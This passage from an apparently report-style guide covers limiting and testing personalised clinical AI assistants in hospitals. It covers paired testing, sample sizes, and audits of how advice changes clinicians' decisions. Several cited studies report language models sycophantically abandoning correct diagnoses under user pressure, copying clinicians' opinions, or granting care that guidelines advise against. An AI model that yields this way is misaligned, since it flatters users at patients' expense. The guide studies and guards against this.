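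Central review takes a lot of staff time. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* reports that Vanderbilt University Medical Center maintains 1,496 order sets, so reviewing each one every two years would mean about three reviews every working day. Users can do most of the reviewing for AI preferences, but many will click "renew" without reading. Before asking whether to keep a preference, the software could show the user one recent answer with it and one without it. Preferences should also expire when the vendor changes the model, since the same instruction may then have a different effect.

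Rarely used settings need the same care as common ones. *Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support*, which describes practice at the US cancer centre City of Hope, argues this about drugs that staff seldom order, because people with little experience of them are less likely to catch a mistake.

Approval by specialty means that cardiologists, for example, agree on one set of sources and templates that they all use. More people check each setting, and the hospital has perhaps 20 configurations to test instead of 600. But a bad choice affects every patient the specialty treats. Agreement is also slow. The hospital in Lim's survey took up to six months to develop its order sets, and one doctor there still found the surgical ones too general to be useful. A department could allow exceptions for subspecialists who explain in writing what their patients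 need.

The last kind of limit applies to the information the model receives. The software sends the assistant the case without the clinician's opinion, stores the answer, and only then sends her opinion. Instructing the model to think independently is not enough, since the model in the trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues had such an instruction and still seemed to copy the doctors. Keeping the answers from before and after the assistant receives the clinician's opinion preserves the benefit of her expertise and lets her see whether the answer changed. The main obstacle is that earlier notes in the patient's record often contain the same opinion, and removing every trace of it could also remove facts the model needs.

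The hospital still has to decide when the doctor sees the independent answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the two orders. Either order is within the limit, as long as the model generates its answer before it receives the doctor's opinion.

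### Choosing a setting within the limits

The hospital can treat the choice among permitted settings as an optimisation problem. The average gain per case is again use times benefit, *u* × *v*, but both now depend on the setting *s*. Let *a*(*s*) be the tool's accuracy on test cases and *r*(*s*) the share of required content that it shows. The hospital should choose the *s* that maximises *u*(*s*) × *v*(*s*), subject to *a*(*s*) ≥ *a*<sub>min</sub> and *r*(*s*) ≥ *r*<sub>min</sub>. The minimum *r*<sub>min</sub> should be 100% for warnings whose absence could kill a patient.

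The floors are needed even though *v* already counts harm, because *v* is an average, and small conveniences in a thousand cases can outweigh the harm from hiding a warning in one. Use is also much easier to measure than benefit, so a committee without floors would be tempted to choose whatever clinicians use most. Floors prevent both mistakes if they apply to the right quantity.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a hospital is choosing between two alert thresholds for 1,000 patients, 60 of whom have sepsis. Setting A has the lower threshold, so it triggers more alerts.

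| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 240 | 120 |
| Patients with sepsis who trigger an alert | 48 | 36 |
| Sensitivity (share of the 60 who trigger an alert) | 80% | 60% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 20% | 30% |
| Share of alerts that staff act on | 30% | 60% |
| Patients with sepsis whose alert leads to action | 14.4 | 21.6 |
| False alarms that staff act on | 57.6 | 50.4 |

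A rule requiring at least 75% sensitivity would allow A and forbid B, even though with B staff act on alerts for 7.2 more patients with sepsis and respond to fewer false alarms. A does better only if staff act on more than 45% of its alerts (21.6 / 48 = 0.45). The rule is misleading here because sensitivity measures only whether alerts sound, not whether staff act on them.

The case for B depends just as much on the response rates. If the ward switches to B and staff still act on only 30% of alerts, 10.8 patients benefit, which is fewer than with A. Staff would have to act on more than 40% of B's alerts for B to beat A at 30%, and the hospital will not know whether they do until staff have worked with B.

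The calculation also assumes that staff act equally often on true and false alerts. Suppose that under A they act on 30% of all alerts but on half of the true ones. They then act for 24 patients with sepsis, more than under B. The figure to measure is therefore how often staff act on alerts for patients who turn out to have sepsis, which can be very different from how often they act on alerts overall.

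B also leaves 24 patients with sepsis without an alert, compared with 12 under A. The hospital could sound the alarm at B's threshold and put the 120 patients between the two thresholds on a list that a nurse checks every shift. If this led staff to act for a quarter of the 12 patients with sepsis on the list, the total number of patients with sepsis for whom staff act would rise from 21.6 to 24.6, as long as the list did not distract staff from the alarms.

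In this example, the minimum accuracy should apply to the risk estimate, which is the same under both settings. The estimate is the required content and must be visible for every patient. The hospital can then choose the alert threshold based on how many patients with sepsis have an alert that leads to action, and keep a lower minimum for sensitivity so that no unit silences nearly all alerts.

### Protecting patient values

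The tool needs patients' values as an input, so the hospital must stop other settings from overwriting them. The woman who thought a missed cancer was as bad as ten needless biopsies has a biopsy threshold of about 9%, and a radiologist's wish for fewer false alarms must not raise it. Her values change what the doctor should do at a given probability of cancer, but they should not change the probability the tool shows.

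Each entry recording a patient's wishes needs her name, the date and the name of the clinician who recorded it. It should apply only to her, and somebody should ask her again when her health changes. Limits on user preferences must not erase it, so before a hospital switches off memory or lets saved instructions expire, it should check that no patient's wishes are stored only there. The entry should not include a patient's belief that she has a particular disease.

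Some customised orders in real care seem to have helped patients. *Custom order entry for Parkinson's medications in the hospital improves timely administration* reviewed 31,404 doses and found that patients were more likely to get them on time when the order used a custom schedule instead of default times. The custom orders were more recent on average, so other improvements at the hospital may explain part of the difference. Still, a blanket ban on customised ordering would have removed these orders along with the 270 insulin scales.

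A hospital can also require tailoring that brings in patient values. With the narrative prompt in *Unlikely Storyteller*, more of a model's replies took the patient's preferences into account, and a hospital could add a tested prompt of this kind to every user's assistant.

### The invented hospital's decisions

The table applies the procedure to the hospital from the inventory. It adds the diagnosis a clinician types into her question, which does not appear in any settings menu.

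| Feature | Class | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Note template | Bounded | Medical wards choose the headings; allergies, medicines and pending results always appear |
| Source filter | Bounded | Each specialty approves its sources with the pharmacy committee; answers say when a major guideline disagrees |
| Standing instruction to be brief | Bounded | Required content stays even if the answer runs over; expires after six months or when the model changes |
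| Standing instruction naming a favoured drug | Fixed | Not allowed; the committee deletes the nine now in force |
| Diagnosis typed into a question | Bounded | The assistant first answers from the case alone, and the doctor can see both answers |
| Patient's recorded wishes | Protected | No user preference can overwrite them |
| Memory | Fixed | Off |
| Sepsis threshold | Fixed until nurses can see the risk estimate, then bounded | Between 6% and 10%, the values now in force, until the hospital has measured responses |
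| Sepsis muting | Fixed until nurses can see the risk estimate, then bounded | At most 12 hours, and it ends early if the estimated risk doubles |
| Learned ranking of signs | Fixed | Signs appear in order of their contribution to the estimate, whatever users click |

Under the muting rule, the alarm that someone dismissed when the patient's risk was 11% would sound again at 22%, well before his risk reached 40%.

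The table omits two entries from the inventory, the vendor's training on user approval and the personal chatbot accounts, because the hospital cannot set them. The hospital can still refuse a model version that agrees too readily. The nine doctors who would lose their favoured-drug instructions are the most likely to turn to personal accounts, so the committee should talk to all of them before it deletes anything. One of them may know something about her patients that belongs in the specialty's settings.

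## Test the tailored tool before release

Before clinicians start using a permitted setting, the committee needs to know how accurate the tool is with that setting and how much of the required content it shows. To measure both, the hospital runs the same cases through the tailored and untailored versions and compares the answers case by case, so case difficulty is the same for both. Lopez and colleagues used this paired design to measure the effect of a doctor's typed opinion. The procedure below adapts it to saved settings, which they did not test.

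### Running the paired test

1. Collect recent cases from the hospital's own records and remove anything that identifies the patient. End each case at the moment when a clinician would have consulted the tool, and delete any diagnosis a doctor had already written in the notes.
2. Have two clinicians independently write down the correct diagnosis, the appropriate next steps and the required content for each case, and have a third settle disagreements. Drop cases that lack the information needed to reach the diagnosis.
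3. Put every case through the untailored version. Record the model version and its reasoning level.
4. Put the same cases, in the same words, through the tool under several user profiles. Use the product as clinicians will get it, including the program that adds missing required content.
5. Run every case five times under each condition.
6. Convert all the answers into plain lists of diagnoses, next steps and warnings, shuffle them, and have clinicians score them without knowing which version produced which.
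7. Challenge the tool's first answers with right and wrong arguments, and record which answers it changes.

Clinicians will not always agree on the answers. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, two clinicians gave the same severity grade to 78.1% of the 114 harmful steps they both rated. When the two grades differed, the researchers kept the more severe one. A hospital could similarly keep a warning on the required list if either clinician wants it there.

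The tailored and untailored versions should receive identically worded questions, because wording alone can change a model's answers. *Green Shielding* (2026) reports that rewriting patients' questions in neutral terms made models' lists of diagnoses more selective and less exhaustive. If the two versions received different wording, nobody could tell whether the wording or the tailoring caused a difference in their answers.

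Without the conversion into plain lists, scorers would recognise the terse profile by its length, and good prose might sway them. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) cites research in which the tone and fluency of models' answers did not always match their correctness.

Four profiles would cover the main risks:

| Profile | What it contains | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | An instruction to answer in under 80 words | Missing warnings and next steps |
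| Favoured diagnosis | Past questions from a user who often suspects reflux | The correct diagnosis moves down the list or disappears |
| Narrow sources | One professional society's guidelines | Advice that ignores contrary evidence |
| Control | Text of similar length that has nothing to do with medicine | Changes caused by the extra text alone |

The hospital should test the favoured-diagnosis profile even if it has banned such instructions, because a specialty's template can give the tool the same hint. The cases should include some patients who do have reflux, because otherwise the test could detect harm from the profile but not any benefit.

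The control profile matters because any added text can change a model's answers. Jain and colleagues found that even invented conversations raised sycophancy by 15 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each case also needs several runs, because answers vary even when nothing has changed. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) asked models medical and scientific questions after a simulated user had voiced a related misconception in an earlier conversation. GPT-5.2 abandoned between 4.3% and 5.2% of its correct answers with commercial memory systems, and 2.2% without any history.

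### Results to report

To measure the effect on accuracy, the hospital counts the cases that tailoring changes from right to wrong (*b*) and from wrong to right (*c*). The change in accuracy across *n* cases is (*c* − *b*) / *n*. The hospital should report *b* and *c* separately to the committee, because a setting that makes 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right leaves accuracy unchanged but changes the advice for 60 patients.

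The test report gives the share of required content missing from each version and lists every missing warning that could have prevented a death. A setting fails if even one of these warnings is missing, because 100% of them must be included.

The change in ranking covers how many places the correct diagnosis moves and the share of cases in which it loses first place or drops below the visible part of the screen. A diagnosis that falls from first to sixth still counts as included in the list, but a hurried doctor may not read that far.

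To test yielding, the hospital measures how often the tool accepts a correct argument (corrigibility) and how often it resists a wrong one (resilience). The wrong arguments should range from plausible to poor. In 20 of the 21 variants that Lopez and colleagues tested, models switched more readily to a plausible wrong diagnosis than to a weaker one. But 78.5% of the time, GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis for one that an expert would not have considered.

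A neutral follow-up question serves as the comparison. In tests by Manoranjan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses in which it had expressed the highest confidence, even when a simulated patient asked such a question without disputing anything.

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) counts a failure only when the model's first diagnosis was correct and it then gave way under pressure. This isolates the effect of pressure, but it can make a tailored tool look better than it is. Suppose the untailored version starts with 80 correct diagnoses out of 100 and abandons 16 of them, or 20%. The tailored version starts with only 70, because the profile has already caused errors in the ten cases where the model was most likely to give way, and it abandons seven, or 10%. Its failure rate is half as high, but it ends with 63 correct diagnoses, compared with 64. The hospital should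 therefore compare failure rates only on cases that both versions first diagnosed correctly, and also report how many diagnoses are correct at the end.

### How many cases the test needs

McNemar's test is the usual test for paired right-or-wrong results. Stata's software manual *power pairedproportions* explains that it compares the two kinds of discordant pair, which here are the cases that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right. Cases that both versions got right, or both got wrong, do not help show which version is better.

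Let *D* be the share of cases that change in either direction and *d* the net loss. The number of cases needed is

*n* = [(1.96√*D* + 0.84√(*D* − *d*²)) / *d*]²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a loss of size *d* if it exists. Zarathu publishes code for this formula. *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test* describes other versions that differ mainly in how they calculate the variance, so another program may give a slightly different number.

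If tailoring turns 8% of cases from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, *D* is 0.11 and *d* is 0.05. The first term is 0.650 and the second 0.276. Their sum divided by 0.05 is 18.52, and squaring that gives 343 cases. The formula gives these numbers for other rates:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss (points) | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 6% | 10 | 171 |
| 8% | 3% | 5 | 343 |
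| 15% | 10% | 5 | 783 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 870 |
| 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5 | 3,452 |

The third row has the same net loss as the second but requires more than twice as many cases, because more answers change in both directions. Random variation between runs causes such changes, and averaging several runs reduces it. For each case, the hospital can subtract one version's share of correct runs from the other's, then average the differences over all cases. Five runs of one case still count as one case, because they provide no information about other patients.

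Testing three profiles creates three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level by three corrects for this and raises the number of cases needed from 343 to 458.

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that a setting is safe. Suppose that in a test of 343 cases there are 20 changes from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The net loss is 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.9 to a loss of 5.6. This loss is not statistically significant, but a loss of 5 points is still possible. The committee should decide in advance what loss it would accept and approve the setting only if the whole interval lies below that limit.

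The hospital needs a different calculation for how often the tool omits a warning that could prevent a death. If the tool omits none in *n* cases that need such a warning, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true omission rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 of these cases. If only one patient in 20 needs such a warning, a random sample would have to contain about 6,000 cases, so the hospital should pick these cases deliberately and report them separately from the accuracy result.

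Scoring takes the most work. Running 343 cases five times each on the untailored version and four profiles produces 8,575 answers. At two minutes per answer, clinicians would need 286 hours to score them all. A program can check for required content and compare diagnoses with the agreed list, so that clinicians score only the answers where the versions differ and a random sample of the rest.

### What existing test sets can replace

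Public test sets can help a hospital reject a poor product before its clinicians spend time on local cases. Several measure over-personalisation, the use of information about a user where it does not belong. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with and without memory on 1,700 questions written around 20 user profiles. Adding memory reduced the models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. On questions built around a false fact, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the error fell from 81.0 out of 100 to between 37.8 and 44.4, depending on the memory system.

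A hospital should look at those separate scores and ignore the total. On more than half of the OP-Bench questions, a model loses marks for giving similar answers to related questions, but two patients with the same infection should usually get similar advice. The questions are also about everyday life, and each allows only one reply. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes newer tasks, such as testing whether a system respects a user's request not to use certain information, but it is not medical either.

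*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the terse profile. One of its five tasks checks whether a user's preference for concise writing makes a model leave required details out of a team report. In a preliminary experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2% when the researchers placed a user's mistaken memory before a factual question. A hospital can write clinical versions of these tasks.

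Bensal and colleagues' test includes 200 questions from medical exams. It is most useful for choosing a memory system. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched from the correct answer to the user's mistaken one 5.7% of the time when given the full conversation, 18.1% with the memory system Zep and 41.2% with another, Mem0. On the medical and scientific questions, no system raised the rate above 3.7%. Bensal and colleagues suspect that memory systems store the user's misconception and discard the assistant's correction. The researchers work for Writer, which sells AI software, and propose their own fixes. Because the test is multiple-choice, it cannot measure whether a saved preference removes a warning from a free-text answer.

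Other test sets put medical models under pressure within one conversation. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 19 models for care that guidelines advise against. The rate at which models gave in ranged from 0% to 100%, and neither larger nor newer models were consistently better. High scores on standard medical tests did not reliably predict resistance, a problem that *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) also warns about. *MedPRESS* (2026) also tests models over several rounds of pressure from patients. These sets can identify a model that gives in too easily, but they apply pressure through what the user says, whereas a saved setting affects the model without the user saying anything.

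### How the test can mislead

Testing on published cases can miss harm if those cases were in the model's training data. Lopez and colleagues compared results on cases published before and after each model's training cut-off and found that models did not do consistently better on the older ones, which is reassuring but only a partial check. Unpublished local cases are safer, if the hospital keeps them private. It should also set some aside until the final test, because a team that adjusts a template until it passes has fitted it to the cases used along the way.

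Local cases also have a weakness, because the recorded diagnosis may include the tool's mistakes if clinicians were already using it when they treated the patient. It is better to use cases in which a biopsy, an operation or the later course of the illness settled the diagnosis.

An AI grader may share the tool's faults, especially if both run on the same model. If the grader's error rate is the same for both versions, it distorts the comparison to a limited extent, but unequal rates can reverse the result. Suppose both versions are wrong in 20% of cases, and the grader overlooks 10% of the untailored version's errors and 30% of the tailored version's. The untailored version will appear 82% accurate and the tailored one 86%, though both are 80% accurate. Clinicians should therefore check a sample of the grader's decisions for each version separately.

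AI graders may be more reliable on safety than on reasoning. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), clinicians comparing answers preferred models told to act as medical professionals in 77.5% of judgements about safety, but in only 59.2% of those about quality of reasoning. The paper treats this as stronger support for its AI graders on safety. A hospital could use software to check for missing warnings and have clinicians judge the reasoning.

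Profiles can also be unrealistic. Bensal and colleagues asked people to rate invented conversations alongside real ones. Most raters found 45 of 50 invented science conversations at least partly realistic, compared with 47 of 50 real ones. Only 19 of the invented conversations got a "very realistic" rating from at least one of the four raters, compared with 48 of the real ones. A hospital can make its profiles more realistic by copying settings from its inventory and asking staff to donate their histories. Jain and colleagues let participants delete messages they did not want to share, and only six of the 38 did so.

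The results for different profiles should stay separate, because an overall average can hide a large loss in one group. If 120 of the invented hospital's 600 users ask for brevity and this lowers accuracy for their patients by 5 points, the average loss across all users is only 1 point, assuming they see equal numbers of patients.

### When to retest

A test result applies to one combination of model, settings and memory system, and a vendor can change any of these. There is little direct evidence on updates to tailored clinical tools, but Lopez and colleagues found that raising GPT-5's reasoning from minimal to low increased the share of answers with the correct diagnosis in first place from 43.9% to 58.0%. However, the same model accepted correct arguments less often at higher reasoning settings, so a hospital cannot assume that an upgrade helps in every respect.

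The hospital should repeat the full test when the vendor changes the model, its reasoning level, its built-in instructions or the way it stores and retrieves memories. It should also repeat the test when its own committee changes a source filter or template, when many users adopt a setting that no profile covered, or when monitoring in live use finds a problem. If none of these happens, repeating the test once a year is reasonable, because new guidelines make some of the agreed answers outdated.

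A shorter rerun can miss a substantial loss. If 11% of answers change, as in the main example, 100 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if it is about 9 points or more. A short rerun is better suited to spotting updates that the vendor has not announced. The hospital could run the same 20 cases through the untailored version every week and call the vendor if the answers shift by more than their usual variation.

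After a model update, the full test should also compare the new untailored version's answers with stored answers from the old untailored version, because training on user approval affects both the tailored and untailored versions.

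## Audit the effect on clinical decisions

Testing before release measures the tool's answers, but patients are affected by clinicians' decisions, which can differ widely from those answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports a randomised trial with written cases in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors scored 76% with its help and 74% without it. A hospital therefore needs a decision audit, a recurring check of how the tool changes what clinicians diagnose, order or prescribe.

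Most experiments on clinicians' responses to AI advice use written cases or stored scans, and they rarely compare a tailored tool with its untailored version. The audit below is therefore based partly on those experiments and partly on argument.

### What to log

For each consultation in the audit, the hospital stores six things:

1. The clinician's judgement before she sees the advice: her leading diagnosis, her next step and how confident she is.
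2. The tailored output, both as the model wrote it and as it appeared on her screen.
3. The settings in force and the model version.
4. A silent untailored output, which the software generates from the same case at the same moment and does not show her.
5. Her final decision, including orders and prescriptions.
6. Later evidence of the right answer, such as a biopsy result or the course of the illness.

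The first item is the hardest to collect, although researchers do so routinely. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists read 223 breast images without AI and then with it. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, so a log that didn't record confidence would have omitted much of the AI's influence. Some teachers already ask for a first judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervision method, DEFT-AI, in which trainees state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's.

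Staff on a busy ward won't do this for every question, so the software could request a reply in a random one in 20 consultations. It must store the reply where the assistant can't read it, or the assistant may copy it. The request may also change the final decision, because people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice less often when the design made them think first. The hospital can check for this by comparing final decisions in consultations with and without the request.

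Some clinicians would also change their minds without any advice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed the same cases again that day after getting a model's help. Part of any change could have come from seeing each case twice. On a ward, a new test result may arrive between the two judgements, so the log needs to record the time of each judgement.

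The software should save the settings with every question. The Brussels assistant lets users switch off the model's reasoning and choose its sources each time, so a monthly export would miss these choices. Griot and colleagues found that radiotherapy doctors there also shared good prompts informally. The software should also save the model's original text, because a program may add missing warnings before the answer reaches the screen. If the hospital keeps only the corrected answer, it can't tell how often a setting removes a warning.

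The silent comparison works best for the first answer in a conversation, since each later question depends on the answers before it. It would still suit most of the Brussels users' messages. They sent 20,225 messages in 14,910 conversations, so about 74% of messages were the first in their conversation.

If a silent output contains a warning about a dangerously high potassium level and the tailored output does not, the hospital also has a duty to act on the warning and can't leave it in a log until the next quarterly review. A program should immediately check silent outputs for required content and show the clinician anything missing from the tailored output. The log should record that the program did so.

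Gaps in the later evidence make the tool look better than it is. A patient whose cancer everyone missed may never have a biopsy, so an audit limited to patients who had biopsies would overlook the worst errors. Experts therefore need to review some patients who had no definitive test.

### What to measure

The omission rate is the share of required items missing from the model's answers. The hospital calculates it for the tailored outputs and for the silent, untailored ones. If the rate is 4% for the tailored outputs and 1% for the untailored ones, the settings account for about three points and the tool itself for the remaining one.

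A helpful switch is a change from a wrong decision to a right one after the clinician sees the advice, and a harmful switch is the reverse. These categories are too crude for doses, because moving from ten units too much insulin to two units too much is an improvement, though both doses are wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* instead scores AI's effect on doctors by combining changes in dose accuracy with changes in the doctor's confidence.

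Measuring appropriate reliance requires two rates. The first is how often a clinician adopts the tool's answer when her own was wrong and the tool's was right. The second is how often she keeps her own answer when it was right and the tool's was wrong. A clinician who accepts every answer from the tool scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who ignores the tool scores the opposite. Both failures occur, and *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject advice because it comes from a machine.

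The last measure is variation between clinicians who treat similar patients. Suppose doctors who told the assistant to be brief order a repeat blood test for heart damage in 60% of their patients with chest pain, and other doctors order it in 75%. The silent output recommends the test for 80% of the first group's patients and 81% of the second's, so the patients seem similar. The tailored output, which the doctors saw, recommends it for 62% and 80%, so the difference in orders matches a difference in recommendations.

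This still doesn't prove that the setting caused the gap, because doctors who like short answers may always have ordered fewer tests. Their orders from before they changed the setting would help settle that. Variation also isn't bad in itself, since patients want different things, and doctors in a specialty who all agreed on a bad template would vary very little.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical hospital audit of 1,000 cases, clinicians start with the right diagnosis in 700. The table shows the results for each version of the tool, assuming clinicians never swap one wrong diagnosis for another.

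| | Untailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right, tool right | 630 | 655 |
| Clinician right, tool wrong | 70 | 45 |
| Harmful switches among these | 14 | 9 |
| Clinician wrong, tool right | 150 | 90 |
| Helpful switches among these | 90 | 54 |
| Both wrong, same diagnosis | 80 | 205 |
| Both wrong, different diagnoses | 70 | 5 |
| Clinician and tool agree at first | 71% | 86% |
| Final decision matches the tool | 81.4% | 92.3% |
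| Right at the end | 776 | 745 |

With the untailored tool, 700 + 90 − 14 = 776 patients end with the right diagnosis, compared with 700 + 54 − 9 = 745 with the tailored tool. Although tailoring leads to 31 fewer correct diagnoses, it raises agreement by 15 points and acceptance by 11, so a hospital that judged the tool by either measure would choose the worse version. Agreement rises mainly because the tailored tool repeats the clinician's mistake in 205 cases instead of 80.

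Other figures would also be falsely reassuring. Harmful switches fall from 14 to 9, which looks like better safety. The tailored tool also beats having no tool, 745 to 700, so a study that compared care before and after its introduction would report a success. Reliance rates would not reveal the problem either, because they are the same for both versions. Clinicians adopt 60% of the corrections they are offered (90 of 150 and 54 of 90) and reject 80% of the bad advice (56 of 70 and 36 of 45), but the tailored version offers them fewer corrections.

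Agreement between the tool and its user is also weaker evidence that a diagnosis is right when the tool is tailored, as with any tool that copies its user. When the two agree, the diagnosis is right in 89% of cases with the untailored tool (630 of 710) and 76% with the tailored one (655 of 860).

The tailored version adds 45 correct diagnoses per 1,000 consultations, compared with 76 for the untailored version. Greater use of the tailored version could still make up the difference, but use would have to rise by about 69%.

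In practice the hospital's clinicians use only the tailored version, so the hospital has to estimate the untailored column from the silent outputs. Those outputs show that the untailored tool would have offered the right answer to 60 more clinicians who were wrong, and a wrong answer to 25 more who were right. Assuming clinicians would have followed its advice at the same rates as the tailored tool's, tailoring prevented 36 corrections and 5 harmful switches, which gives the net loss of 31.

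That condition may not hold, because a clinician may find advice in her preferred style more persuasive. To check, the hospital could show the untailored output in a random share of consultations and compare final decisions. This test needs about 3,000 cases with each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 31 per 1,000. The silent comparison of the paired outputs' accuracy needs only about 540 cases, by the formula for paired tests, if the only changes are the 60 and 25 in the example. A sensible hospital would run the silent comparison all the time and use the larger test when a problem shows up.

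### What clinicians do with wrong advice

The example assumes that clinicians reject 80% of bad advice. Experiments suggest that the real figure can be much lower, though many of them can't separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of hard cases.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

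Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong alone. These gaps therefore don't measure the harm done by wrong advice, though they are often read that way. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include readings without AI, by nine readers on 20 brain scans. Among scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. The sample is tiny, with 30 readings per group, but it suggests that an audit should report results by readers' experience.

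A tool can also mislead clinicians by omitting a finding. A study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* found that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A saved preference that removes a finding could have a similar effect, although the study did not test this.

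*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, reports an experiment in which clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points over the baseline with a standard AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw explanations of the AI's predictions and 231 did not. The explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased model, so a hospital can't assume that clinicians will catch a tailored tool's errors just because it explains its predictions.

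Those experiments used older kinds of AI or imitations of it. Results with language models point the same way but are less certain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors answered, saw a model's output and answered again. When the output was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. The odds ratio was 46, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to almost 5,900, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. An unchanged answer also isn't evidence of harm, because a wrong suggestion doesn't help a doctor correct her own mistake.

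Training may not solve the problem. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's errors still misled doctors who had been taught about AI. He also cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weakly designed ones, which can't establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) has the most useful design for a hospital to copy. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the doctors anything. After adjustment, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three answers in 74.6% of consultations with the display and 62.3%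 without it.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations with the display (57%). In consultations where the assistant ran in the background and doctors could not see its suggestion, they made the matching error in 19 of 47 (40%). The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be due to chance. Even so, an audit without the background outputs could overstate the tool's effect by counting all 29 shared mistakes as automation bias.

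Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the display raised accuracy most in the hardest cases, by about 44 points, and lowered it by about 8 points in the easiest. They defined difficulty by how well the doctors without the display had done, so luck exaggerates this pattern. A case that those doctors happened to get right counts as easy, and the display then has little room to help. The assistant's maker employs one of the authors. The doctors also could not use their normal reference sources, which probably made the tool look more useful than it would in a clinic.

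### What clinical notes can reveal

A hospital could look for AI's influence in the notes its clinicians already write, to avoid interrupting them. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this within a randomised trial in real care, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. At two hospitals in western China, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used the chatbot on their own than for those who didn't.

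To test whether the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's views, the researchers took 576 notes about patients who had used it and 300 about patients who hadn't. They trained a program on two-thirds of the notes to tell the two groups apart, then tested it on the rest. Its F1 score was 0.57 (P = 0.81), about what tossing a coin would score with this mix of notes. F1 combines the share of notes the program labels as AI-assisted that really are with the share of assisted notes it finds. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

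Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence against direct adoption. It is reasonable evidence that doctors weren't copying the reports wholesale or all shifting towards the same diagnoses. But the researchers had doctors read the report on the patient's phone so that they couldn't paste it into their notes. A hospital whose assistant opens beside the note can't assume the same result.

The test is also poor at detecting changes in individual decisions. In the worked example, the untailored tool changes 104 of 1,000 diagnoses. The doctors would write all 1,000 notes in their own words, and a note with a mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia reads much like one with a correct diagnosis. If the tool changed some diagnoses from pneumonia to heart failure and as many others from heart failure to pneumonia, the notes as a whole might look unchanged. Finding the errors would require comparing each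 patient's diagnosis with the correct one.

The reports matched the doctors' diagnoses in 66.7% of cases, and more than a quarter of the notes had no diagnosis to compare. The chatbot had not interviewed the control patients, so nobody knows how often its reports would have matched the notes of doctors who hadn't seen the reports. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named the diagnostic suggestions among the tool's most valuable features, which suggests the suggestions had some influence. The null result therefore can't replace a log of doctors' judgements before and after they see the tool's advice.

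### Why voluntary reports are not enough

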